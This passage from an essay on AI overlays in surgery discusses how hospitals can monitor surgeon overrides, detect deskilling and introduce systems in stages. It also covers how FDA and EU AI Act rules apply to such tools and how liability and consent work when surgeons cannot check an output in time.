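Once surgeons use a system on patients, the hospital can log how often they override it. Velicki and colleagues include override patterns among the things institutions should monitor. But the override rate depends on how often the AI is wrong, how many wrong outputs surgeons catch, and how many correct ones they reject, so the same rate could come mostly from catching wrong outputs at one hospital and mostly from rejecting correct ones at another.

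| Per 1,000 outputs | Hospital A | Hospital B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong outputs | 20 | 100 |
| Wrong outputs overridden | 18 | 10 |
| Correct outputs overridden | 10 | 18 |
| Total overrides | 28 | 28 |
| Wrong outputs accepted | 2 | 90 |

Hospitals A and B both have an override rate of 2.8%, but surgeons in Hospital A catch 90% of the errors of a very good system, while those in Hospital B catch 10% of the errors of a much worse one. A manager who saw only the override rate might conclude that surgeons at both hospitals catch errors well.

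To tell these cases apart, the hospital has to review outputs that surgeons accepted as well as those they overrode. In a random sample of 200 accepted outputs, reviewers would typically find about 18 errors in Hospital B and none or one in Hospital A. They should judge the outputs without knowing what the surgeon did, and use later evidence where they can, such as a scan or what the surgeon found after exposing the anatomy.

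When an overlay is optional, it may not be clear what counts as an override. A surgeon who carries on with her own plan leaves no record of whether she rejected the outline on the second monitor or never looked at it. A pedal log shows when the overlay was on, and a recording shows what it displayed. If she also says briefly why she is ignoring it, the team can later check whether she was right. Having to make a spoken comment discourages disagreement less than having to fill in a form each time.

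The London team recorded the surgical video, the overlays and the operating room, and an observer took structured notes. Recordings like these let reviewers find wrong outlines that nobody mentioned at the time. They show whether the surgeon moved her instrument towards the wrong area, but not whether she had noticed the error and was being careful. Reviewers could ask her soon afterwards, though people who know about an error tend to remember having suspected it.

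### Introducing a system in stages

IDEAL is a framework for evaluating surgical innovations in stages, from the first idea to long-term use. DECIDE-AI is a guideline for reporting early clinical studies of AI decision support. Neither sets a detection rate that a system must reach. The London programme followed both. The table adds what a hospital could learn about wrong outputs at each stage.

| Stage | In the London programme | What a hospital could learn about wrong outputs |
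|---|---|---|
| 0: before use on patients | Simulator study with 19 neurosurgeons | How many seeded errors surgeons catch |
| 1: first patients | Six operations with the system, by one surgeon's team | Which errors occur in real anatomy |
| 2a: development | Planned larger series with more teams at one hospital | Whether surgeons check less once the system is familiar |
| 2b: exploration | Planned evaluation at several hospitals | Whether errors and detection differ elsewhere |

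Khan, Mao and colleagues noticed extra curiosity about the system in the first operation, and again when they added the carotid outlines. They want later studies to examine how surgeons use it once the curiosity has passed. People who are curious about a new display probably look at it more critically than they will a year later, so good detection in the first month may not last.

The system also changes. The London team used four versions of its model in six operations. The first version outlined only the sella, so a seeded-error test of it could not have measured how surgeons respond when a later version fails to outline a carotid. A hospital should repeat at least a short test after any update that changes what surgeons see or how often the model is wrong.

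The SMART-OR framework of Lia and colleagues covers the periods before, during and after a system's introduction into everyday use, with separate training for each role. Surgeons learn how the developers trained and validated the model and what to do when they disagree with it. Nurses practise setting up the system outside the operating room, and engineers learn to maintain it. Support staff attend every operation for the first two weeks, are available within minutes for the next two, and hold scheduled check-ins until week eight. From the third month, the hospital's normal IT service takes over.

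This schedule makes sense for fixing cables and software, but support fades just as surgeons may be getting less watchful. The third month would be a good time to repeat the seeded-error test. The framework also recommends respected surgeons as champions and visible endorsement by leaders. These could make the technology more popular but also make it harder for a junior doctor to say that an outline is wrong. Champions could reduce this problem by talking openly about outputs they have rejected. Lia and colleagues say that they still need to validate the framework in practice, and because it is based on interviews, it reflects what staff expect to help.

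### Keeping the skill to work without AI

Most of these arrangements depend on surgeons who can read the anatomy without AI. If they lose that skill, their first judgements become less accurate and they catch fewer errors.

The best-known evidence that doctors lose skill when they use AI routinely is the colonoscopy study that Sánchez reviews. Doctors' detection of adenomas without AI fell by six percentage points, or about a fifth, after they began using it routinely. The main objection to blaming AI is that the patients examined without it may have differed between the two periods, or the doctors may have been busier in the second. The result also may not apply to a surgeon who looks at an overlay twice in an operation, because colonoscopists use AI to help with a visual search for polyps. Velicki and colleagues consider a similar loss of manual skill plausible in heart surgery but say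 that nobody has established it.

Even a real loss of unaided skill wouldn't necessarily make AI harmful overall. In a separate trial, detection was 14.4 percentage points higher with AI. If the loss of skill lowers detection by 6 points when AI is unavailable, patients as a group still benefit unless it is unavailable more than about 70% of the time. This comparison is rough because the figures come from different studies. It also matters less for surgery, because a surgeon needs her unaided skill even while the system is running, to recognise its mistakes.

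To find out whether its surgeons are losing skill, a hospital can test them without AI before it introduces a system and regularly afterwards. It should introduce the system to some teams later than others so that it can compare them. If unaided scores fall by six points among early users and by four among teams that don't have the system yet, only about two points are plausibly due to AI. Counts of each surgeon's operations can't replace these tests, since a surgeon could complete hundreds of operations with the overlay on and never need to find the sella without it.

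Trainees risk never acquiring the skill. Velicki and colleagues suggest asking whether trainees still perform as well once the guidance is removed. A trainee could identify the structures unaided, then switch on the overlay to compare, and switch it off again before continuing. A trainee interviewed by Lia and colleagues valued being able to turn the model off to learn what safe and unsafe areas look like on normal anatomy.

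Surgeons also need a practised fallback. For the pituitary operation, this means keeping the Doppler probe and conventional navigation in the room, and regularly operating with the overlay off. In simulations, testers could switch the system off without warning just before the surgeon opens the bone, or make it show a wrong outline while the navigation fails. If she can neither continue nor stop safely in the simulator, the hospital shouldn't yet rely on her to do so with a patient.

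## Who is responsible when the surgeon cannot check

A surgeons' society and the US device regulator make different assumptions about urgent decisions. *Risk and liability in the deployment of AI systems for surgery* (Hashimoto, Marwaha and colleagues, 2026), a white paper written for the Society of American Gastrointestinal and Endoscopic Surgeons (SAGES), describes surgeons as the ultimate clinical decision-makers and says they should not give up their judgement to an AI system. In *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), its guidance on which programs count as medical devices, FDA reasons that a professional facing a critical, time-sensitive decision is "unlikely to have sufficient time" to review the basis of a recommendation independently.

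Both statements can be true, but together they can leave a surgeon responsible for a check that the FDA assumes she can't make. The FDA gives its statement as the reason for a rule and does not say how many seconds are too few.

### Which software the FDA treats as a device

Since the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, US law has excluded some decision support software from the definition of a medical device. To qualify, the software has to meet four criteria:

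1. It does not acquire, process or analyse medical images, signals from laboratory tests, or patterns and signals from measuring systems such as heart monitors.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as a diagnosis, a single blood result or a clinical guideline.
3. It supports a health professional with recommendations and does not replace or direct her judgement.
4. It enables her to review the basis of each recommendation independently, so that she doesn't rely primarily on the software.

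Software for urgent decisions counts as a device under both the 2022 and 2026 versions of the FDA's guidance, but the main reason is now that the professional lacks the time to review it. The 2022 version dealt with urgent decisions under the third criterion, and the 2026 version moves them to the fourth. A correction on 29 January deleted a leftover reference, though many of the examples still cite both criteria.

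The FDA adds that automation bias increases in urgent situations, because users can't adequately consider other information. Experiments on time pressure only partly support this, because people who had already formed an answer sometimes followed the AI less when they had to hurry.

The table applies the criteria to the kinds of output that surgeons and their teams receive.

| AI output | What the software analyses | Is it a device? |
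|---|---|---|
| Outline on live video | Images | Yes, however much time the surgeon has |
| Surgical plan | Scans | Yes, however much time she has |
| Blood pressure warning | A continuous wave | Yes, however much time the team has |
| Tumour type from DNA | Sequencing data | Yes, however much time the team has |
| Sepsis alarm | Entries in the patient's record | Yes, partly because the decision is urgent |
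| Risk of death within a year of a lung transplant | Entries in the patient's record | The FDA does not intend to enforce device rules if the software meets the other criteria |

Urgency therefore affects how the FDA classifies software only when the software works from records. The FDA contrasts the lung transplant score, which helps a team plan before surgery, with software that uses near real-time measurements to predict death during the operation or hospital stay and prompts staff to act immediately. It regulates the second kind as a device. It makes the same distinction between software that predicts a patient's future risk of a heart attack or stroke and software that predicts the risk in the next 24 hours.

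A score like the one for the aneurysm patient could avoid device regulation if the surgeon can review its basis. To make that review possible, the FDA recommends that developers describe the intended patients, the inputs, the data behind the model and the test results. The output should also flag missing or unexpected values. If a score replaced a missing blood result with the median without flagging it, the surgeon would not know that the result was missing, which she needs to know.

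The four criteria are law, but the guidance is a non-binding description of the FDA's current thinking. When software is a device, its maker may need the FDA's clearance or approval before selling it. Hashimoto and colleagues explain that the agency's framework requires more evidence and closer monitoring when the software has more influence on care and the patient's condition is more serious. People who have months for the task then do some of the checking before the operation.

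A surgeon keeps her own duties to the patient even when the software she uses is regulated as a medical device. Device status determines what the maker must do before and after selling the software, while a malpractice court examines how the surgeon treated the patient. The FDA classifies software by its intended use, which may differ from its actual use. Hashimoto and colleagues give the example of a surgeon who applies a risk score validated for elective hernia repair to an emergency trauma patient. A regulator who reviewed that score for planned surgery would have learned little about its accuracy in an emergency.

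### Human oversight under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 divides the duty of human oversight between the makers of high-risk systems and the organisations that use them. Article 14 requires makers to design these systems so that people can understand their limits, stay alert to automation bias, interpret and override their output, and stop them. Article 26 requires organisations such as hospitals to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

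Neither article sets a minimum time for a check or a minimum detection rate. A hospital could appear to satisfy much of both lists by giving a trained surgeon a pedal that turns off an overlay, even if she can't tell a wrong outline from a right one. A strict reading of "effective" oversight would require more, but regulators and courts have not yet established how much.

These articles do not yet apply to surgical devices. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act in July and postponed the obligations for high-risk systems, partly because technical standards were late. According to the European Parliament, the obligations start on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety laws. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) lists medical devices in the second group and states that the dates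 are fixed, even if the standards are late again.

| Date | Effect on AI that counts as a medical device |
|---|---|
| 27 July 2026 | The amendments entered into force |
| 2 August 2027 | Deadline for the Commission to specify where device law can replace parts of the Act |
| 2 August 2028 | Obligations for high-risk systems begin, including Articles 14 and 26 |
| 2 August 2030 | Deadline for high-risk systems intended for public authorities, including older systems |

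Until then, EU device law continues to apply, and so does the AI Act's general duty to support staff in learning about AI. The amendments softened this duty, so a hospital does not have to guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level of AI knowledge. Mondaq's *The Digital Omnibus On AI Enters Into Force Today* (2026) notes that Article 26 keeps its stricter requirements for competence and training.

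The Act's high-risk rules will cover a system already on the market in August 2028 only if its design changes significantly afterwards. The exception is systems intended for public authorities, which must comply by 2030 even if unchanged. A private hospital could therefore buy an overlay in 2027 and use it unchanged without Article 14 or 26 ever applying. Surgical models often change, however, as the London team's did, so whether the rules apply could depend on whether regulators count retraining as a significant design change.

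Device makers will follow the assessment procedure in device law, which will also cover the AI Act's requirements, so they will not need a separate approval. The Commission can also limit some of those requirements where device law protects patients at least as well. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents* lists the requirements it can limit as Articles 9 to 15 and 17 to 25, which include the maker's duty to design for oversight but not the hospital's duty to assign competent people.

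The European Commission's (2025) proposal to reform device law would also move devices from Section A to Section B of the list of product laws in the AI Act's first annex. Most of the high-risk rules would then not apply to them directly (LexisNexis, *European Commission seeks to ease AI Act burden*, 2025). On 3 December 2026, the European Parliament's public health committee backed removing duplicate requirements for AI devices (Calea Europeană, *PE sprijină stimularea inovării și dezvoltarea de noi dispozitive medicale*). The committee also wants health institutions to have rules on documentation and human oversight for high-risk devices. This is a negotiating position and not yet law.

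If lawmakers weaken the maker's duties but keep the hospital's, hospitals will be responsible for oversight that they can only partly provide. A hospital can train its surgeons and decide when to use an overlay, but it usually can't change how the software displays uncertainty or which structures the model recognises.

### Following a wrong output and rejecting a right one

In a malpractice case, the patient must show that a clinician fell below the standard of care and that this caused harm. Hashimoto and colleagues explain that courts compare the clinician with a reasonably competent colleague from the same field in a similar situation. For an urgent decision, the situation should include the time available. A fair comparison is with a competent surgeon who had the same ten seconds and the same poor view, rather than with an expert witness who can replay the video.

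By one account, a surgeon who follows a wrong AI output is negligent if a reasonably prudent surgeon would have recognised the error. Courts have been reluctant to excuse doctors who relied on faulty guidelines or diagnostic software, and judges have said that doctors must verify critical information independently. Those cases may not show how a court would judge a surgeon who had no time to verify the output, and Hashimoto and colleagues say there is little formal precedent on AI.

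A surgeon can also harm a patient by rejecting a correct output. Hashimoto and colleagues ask whether ignoring a potentially superior recommendation would be negligent, but don't answer. The answer probably depends on what competent surgeons normally do. Live overlays are mostly still in trials, so a surgeon who ignores one is following ordinary practice. If most surgeons came to rely on overlays, a surgeon would need a better reason to ignore one. The patient would still have to show that following the output would have prevented the injury.

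Keeping to standard care may not protect a surgeon from blame. Hashimoto and colleagues cite a survey in which members of the public judged scenarios involving AI advice. Clinicians who rejected advice to depart from standard care were no less likely to be held liable after a bad outcome. Leivaditis and colleagues describe another survey, which asked the US public and physicians who is responsible for AI-assisted errors.

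| Responsible party | Public | Physicians |
|---|---|---|
| Clinician | 66.0% | 57.3% |
| Software vendor | 32.9% | 43.8% |
| Healthcare organisation | 22.6% | 29.2% |

The columns add up to more than 100%, so respondents could evidently name more than one party. The public, from which jurors are drawn, blamed clinicians more often and vendors less often than physicians did. But a survey is only a rough guide to what a jury would decide, because jurors hear experts explain what the surgeon could have known, receive instructions from a judge and discuss the case with one another. These results also don't show whether people blame a clinician less when she had only seconds to decide.

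Leivaditis and colleagues describe six focus groups in which 18 surgeons, 11 from the EU and seven from the United States, agreed that surgeons remain responsible when they use AI. But they were uncertain about the manufacturer's liability and thought AI might change the standard of care.

Fear of liability could also change how surgeons use an output. If the system records every alert, a surgeon may worry that a lawyer will later ask why she ignored one, and some participants in the trauma experiment had similar worries. Leivaditis and colleagues recommend that clinicians record their reasons when they depart materially from an AI recommendation. This works well when a surgeon changes a plan the day before an operation. After an emergency, she has to reconstruct her reasons already knowing the outcome, so a recording of what the screen showed would be more reliable evidence than her account.

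### Claims against the maker and the hospital

A patient may also have a claim against the company that made the software. Hashimoto and colleagues list defective design, inadequate testing, failure to perform as advertised and failure to warn as grounds for such a claim. The company might be liable, for example, if it did not warn surgeons that nobody had validated the system for certain patients.

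A single wrong outline does not prove the software was defective, since even a good model makes some mistakes. The patient has a stronger case if the maker concealed a known weakness or could have used a safer design. Suppose a company sold an overlay that found as little of the carotid arteries as the London model did in testing, and told surgeons only that the system was "highly accurate". Surgeons could then assume a blank area was safe. A warning before the operation would have been their main protection, because they could not discover the weakness while operating.

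Claims of this kind can be slow and depend on technical records. The rulings so far in the TruDi lawsuits concern access to evidence. A European product liability directive adopted in 2024 treats software as a product, so an injured person can claim for a defect without proving the maker was negligent. As adopted, it covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026.

According to Hashimoto and colleagues, a hospital could also be negligent if it uses an unreliable system, uses one in a setting it isn't approved for, fails to install updates, or keeps using a system that performs poorly. Its contract with the maker may include disclaimers or require the hospital to cover the maker's losses. Hospital managers should read those terms before they accept a promise that the surgeon will catch any errors.

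A developer, a hospital and a surgeon can all contribute to the same injury. Suppose the developer trains an AI overlay on patients with healthy gallbladders and doesn't mention this in the manual. The hospital switches it on for every gallbladder operation. A surgeon treating a severely inflamed gallbladder sees the outline, doesn't fully expose the ducts and cuts the main bile duct. Each could have prevented the injury. Blaming only the surgeon would leave the developer's and hospital's failures uncorrected for the next patient.

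### Whether there can be a duty to do the impossible

Many philosophers hold that people have a duty to do something only if they can do it. On this view, a surgeon has no duty to detect an error that nobody in her position could detect. Similarly, under the conditions for effective oversight, a person is morally responsible only if she could know enough to act.

A surgeon who has only ten seconds and cannot check the AI's output may be able to stop cutting, press on a bleeding vessel, turn off the display or call for help. She still has a duty to take such a step if a competent surgeon would. She may also have had a duty to prepare, by learning which structures the system misses and by practising without it.

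Leivaditis and colleagues believe the clinical team can't delegate some duties, including interpreting an output in context, challenging it, recognising failure and rescuing the patient. But a duty the team can't delegate can still be impossible to fulfil. If only the surgeon may recognise a failure and she has no way to do so, making her responsible does not protect the patient. The hospital should change the arrangement or stop using the system for that decision.

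When a patient is injured, the surgeon should explain what happened, arrange further treatment and help to find the cause, even if she couldn't have prevented the injury. Patients need someone who will do this without first arguing about fault. In this sense, surgeons could be said to accept responsibility for whatever happens in their operating room. But owing the patient this help doesn't mean that the surgeon deserves blame or punishment.

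### The earlier choice to use the system

Another argument traces responsibility back to an earlier decision. A drunk driver may be unable to brake in time, but we blame him because he chose to drink and drive. By the same argument, if a surgeon turns on an overlay knowing that she won't be able to check it during sudden bleeding, she is responsible for the result because she could have left it off.

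The comparison works only if the surgeon made the earlier choice freely, could have foreseen the danger and chose badly. If a hospital requires the system or builds it into the only available monitor, much of the responsibility lies with the managers who made that decision. The maker may also have hidden the danger, so that a careful surgeon could not have foreseen it.

Even if a surgeon freely chose to turn on an AI overlay and knew the risks, her choice may have been right. Suppose surgeons injure an artery in 50 of every 10,000 operations without the overlay. Using it prevents 35 of those injuries but causes five new ones when surgeons follow outlines they can't check, so the total falls to 20. A surgeon who turns it on lowers her patients' risk, whereas a drunk driver puts others at greater risk. She has done nothing wrong that the five patients injured because of the overlay could blame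 her for. They are still owed an explanation and perhaps compensation.

Those figures are invented, and researchers have not yet shown that overlays prevent injuries. Outside a trial, a surgeon therefore can't justify using one by assuming that it reduces harm overall. If she uses it only for orientation, with Doppler and ordinary navigation available, she needs less justification because she doesn't depend on it. She needs a much stronger justification if she plans to follow the overlay when she can't check it.

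Tracing can also count against a surgeon who rejects AI. If good trials showed that a system prevented many injuries, refusing to learn how to use it would also be an earlier choice to which responsibility could be traced. If the surgeon then ignored a correct warning because she didn't understand the display, having only ten seconds wouldn't fully excuse her.

### Blame for failures that others control

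Leivaditis and colleagues warn against using the surgeon as a "liability sink" for failures she cannot meaningfully control. The AI's maker controls the training data and the design of the display, and the hospital controls purchasing and maintenance. If the surgeon bears all the blame, the maker and the hospital have less reason to fix the system.

The best argument for holding the surgeon alone responsible is that everyone in the operating room knows who decides, and the surgeon has a strong reason to be careful. If responsibility is spread across a company, a hospital and a regulator, each may assume that another has done the checking.

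How much this helps depends on how many errors surgeons can catch by being careful. Suppose 50 of every 1,000 outputs are wrong and surgeons normally catch 10% of those errors, which leaves 45. The maker could halve the number of wrong outputs.

| Improvement | Errors that remain | Errors prevented |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45 | – |
| Maker halves the wrong outputs | 22.5 | 22.5 |
| Surgeons try harder with seconds to check, and catch 15% | 42.5 | 2.5 |
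| Surgeons try harder with a day to check, and catch 80% | 10 | 35 |

With these invented numbers, when surgeons have only seconds to check an output, pressure on the maker prevents nine times as many errors as pressure on surgeons. When they have a day, pressure on surgeons prevents more. This supports holding surgeons to a high standard for plans they have time to study, but it gives much less support to blaming them for errors in urgent outputs, even if the rule is clear.

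Responsibility can be shared and still be clear if each party knows its duties in advance. The table combines the main duties from the reviews by Hashimoto and colleagues and by Leivaditis and colleagues.

| Party | Main duties |
|---|---|
| Maker | Design and test the system, state its limits and control updates |
| Hospital | Test it locally, train and credential staff, monitor errors and withdraw it if necessary |
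| Surgeon | Decide whether the output applies, look for conflicts with other evidence, rescue the patient and explain what happened |
| Regulator | Authorise the system and monitor it after release |

In a white paper, Hashimoto and colleagues suggest making one executive responsible for all the clinical AI in a hospital and keeping a list of approved systems, much as hospitals do for drugs. They also want surgeons to hold credentials for particular tools, because knowing when to override a system is a mental skill that a surgeon may not acquire just by using the system often. Small hospitals may lack the staff for this, so they recommend that these hospitals work with specialty societies and insurers. Surgeons seem open to outside control. In a survey of 412 cardiothoracic respondents that Leivaditis and colleagues describe, 67% supported external regulation of clinical AI.

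Leivaditis and colleagues propose judging a system by its actual influence rather than its label. If staff nearly always follow a tool that its maker calls advisory, the hospital should treat it as making decisions. For systems that could contribute to irreversible harm during an operation, they ask for safety evidence from prospective studies, an immediate override, a way to rescue the patient and a record of the software version.

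### What patients should be told

Before an operation, a surgeon has to explain the procedure, its benefits and risks, and the reasonable alternatives. When AI is involved, Hashimoto and colleagues think she should also explain what the system does, how it could fail, and what training and experience she has with it. They suggest she describe safeguards, such as her role in cross-checking and overriding its recommendations.

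That last suggestion could mislead a patient. If the surgeon says she will check everything the system shows, he will probably assume she can. In the pituitary operation, she could tell him that she will use a Doppler probe to check the outline before she opens the bone. She should add that during sudden bleeding she may have no time to check the display, and explain what the team has practised for that.

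Leivaditis and colleagues argue that the surgeon should explain AI more fully the more it influences the decision. She doesn't have to describe every program in the hospital, and software that sharpens a scan needs less discussion than software that changes which operation she recommends. They cite a survey of 1,000 people, who considered information about AI more important when it was involved in the doctor's decision. Preferences also varied with age, sex and income, so the surgeon should ask how much the patient wants to know.

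Other researchers whom Leivaditis and colleagues cite would base disclosure on how autonomous the model is, how far it departs from usual practice, whether patients deal with it directly and how much clinical risk it adds. Disclosure should also depend on whether the surgeon can check the output in time, because a patient might accept an overlay that the surgeon can verify but refuse one that the surgeon would have to follow blindly.

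Hashimoto and colleagues also want surgeons to discuss the option of operating without AI and any expected difference in results. As of late 2026, nobody knows whether a live overlay prevents injuries. The surgeon can still offer it as part of a trial, or as an aid to orientation, if she says so.

Consent has limited legal effects. Hashimoto and colleagues note that an unavoidable complication does not automatically make anyone liable if the surgeon explained the risk properly. But accepting that an outline may be wrong does not mean accepting that the hospital will skip a safety update. The white paper also suggests that a surgeon who doesn't disclose that she lacks certification for an AI tool could breach the duty of informed consent, even if she operates competently. This depends on certification programmes that the white paper only proposes.

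Unconscious trauma patients can't consent, and they are among the patients for whom the team has the least time to check an output. The hospital has to decide on their behalf, before they arrive, whether using the system is better than not using it. It could ask former patients and their families to help decide. If the AI influenced a patient's treatment, the team should tell the patient or their family afterwards.

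### A decision in ten seconds

Suppose the pituitary surgeon has opened the bone when blood fills the view. A newer version of the AI system marks a point on the left as the source. She has about ten seconds before she loses sight of the anatomy, so she presses packing against that point. The bleeding is coming from the right. She finds the source a minute later, but the patient has a stroke.

She couldn't have checked the mark, and she isn't to blame for missing the error. In a malpractice case, the main question should be whether a competent surgeon with the same view might reasonably have pressed there. If the blood was visibly coming from the right and she followed the mark anyway, she had evidence against it and could be at fault despite the lack of time.

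Otherwise, responsibility depends mostly on what people did before the operation. If the maker advertised the system for use during bleeding but had tested it only on clear video, the maker is mainly responsible. If the manual warned against using it during bleeding and the hospital never told its staff, the hospital is mainly responsible. If the team had agreed to switch the system off whenever blood covered the view and the surgeon left it on, she bears some of the responsibility, because she could have switched it off with a pedal without having to judge whether the mark was right.

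Everyone may also have acted well. The maker may have tested the system during bleeding and found that it located the source faster and more accurately than surgeons alone. The hospital may have trained the team, and the patient may have understood the risk. In that case, nobody deserves blame for the stroke. The hospital should still investigate it, report it to the maker and tell the patient what happened.

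If the mark had been correct and she had ignored it, it would be hard to blame her while such systems are new. She would have been following her training in an emergency, unable to tell whether to trust this mark over her own reading of the surgical field. That would change if trials showed that surgeons who followed the marks saved more patients, and if her hospital had trained her to follow them.

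### A decision with a day to spare

A surgeon planning a brain biopsy receives the software's proposed needle path on Monday for an operation on Tuesday. The path runs through a small artery that is visible on the original scan but missing from the software's three-dimensional model. She looks at the model for two minutes and approves the path without opening the scan, and during the operation the needle tears the artery.

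The surgeon could have checked the needle's path because she had the scan, the skill to read it and enough time. A reasonably prudent surgeon would probably have done so before inserting the needle. The software made the first mistake, but that doesn't excuse her. The maker may share responsibility if it knew the software often missed small arteries and didn't warn users.

The hospital may share responsibility too, because a surgeon who has a day to review plans can have very little free time in it. If the surgeon had 12 plans to approve and each needed 20 minutes, a proper review would have taken four hours. A manager who scheduled operations for all of Monday left her no time to do it. She still bears some responsibility, because she could have refused to approve the plans or postponed the biopsy, but the manager made the safe choice much harder.

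If the artery had been too small to appear on the scan, the surgeon could not have found it however long she studied the images. She would then be responsible for things she could control, such as choosing a path with a sensible margin and telling the patient that the needle could hit a vessel the scan doesn't show. The maker would be responsible for stating the smallest vessel the software can detect.
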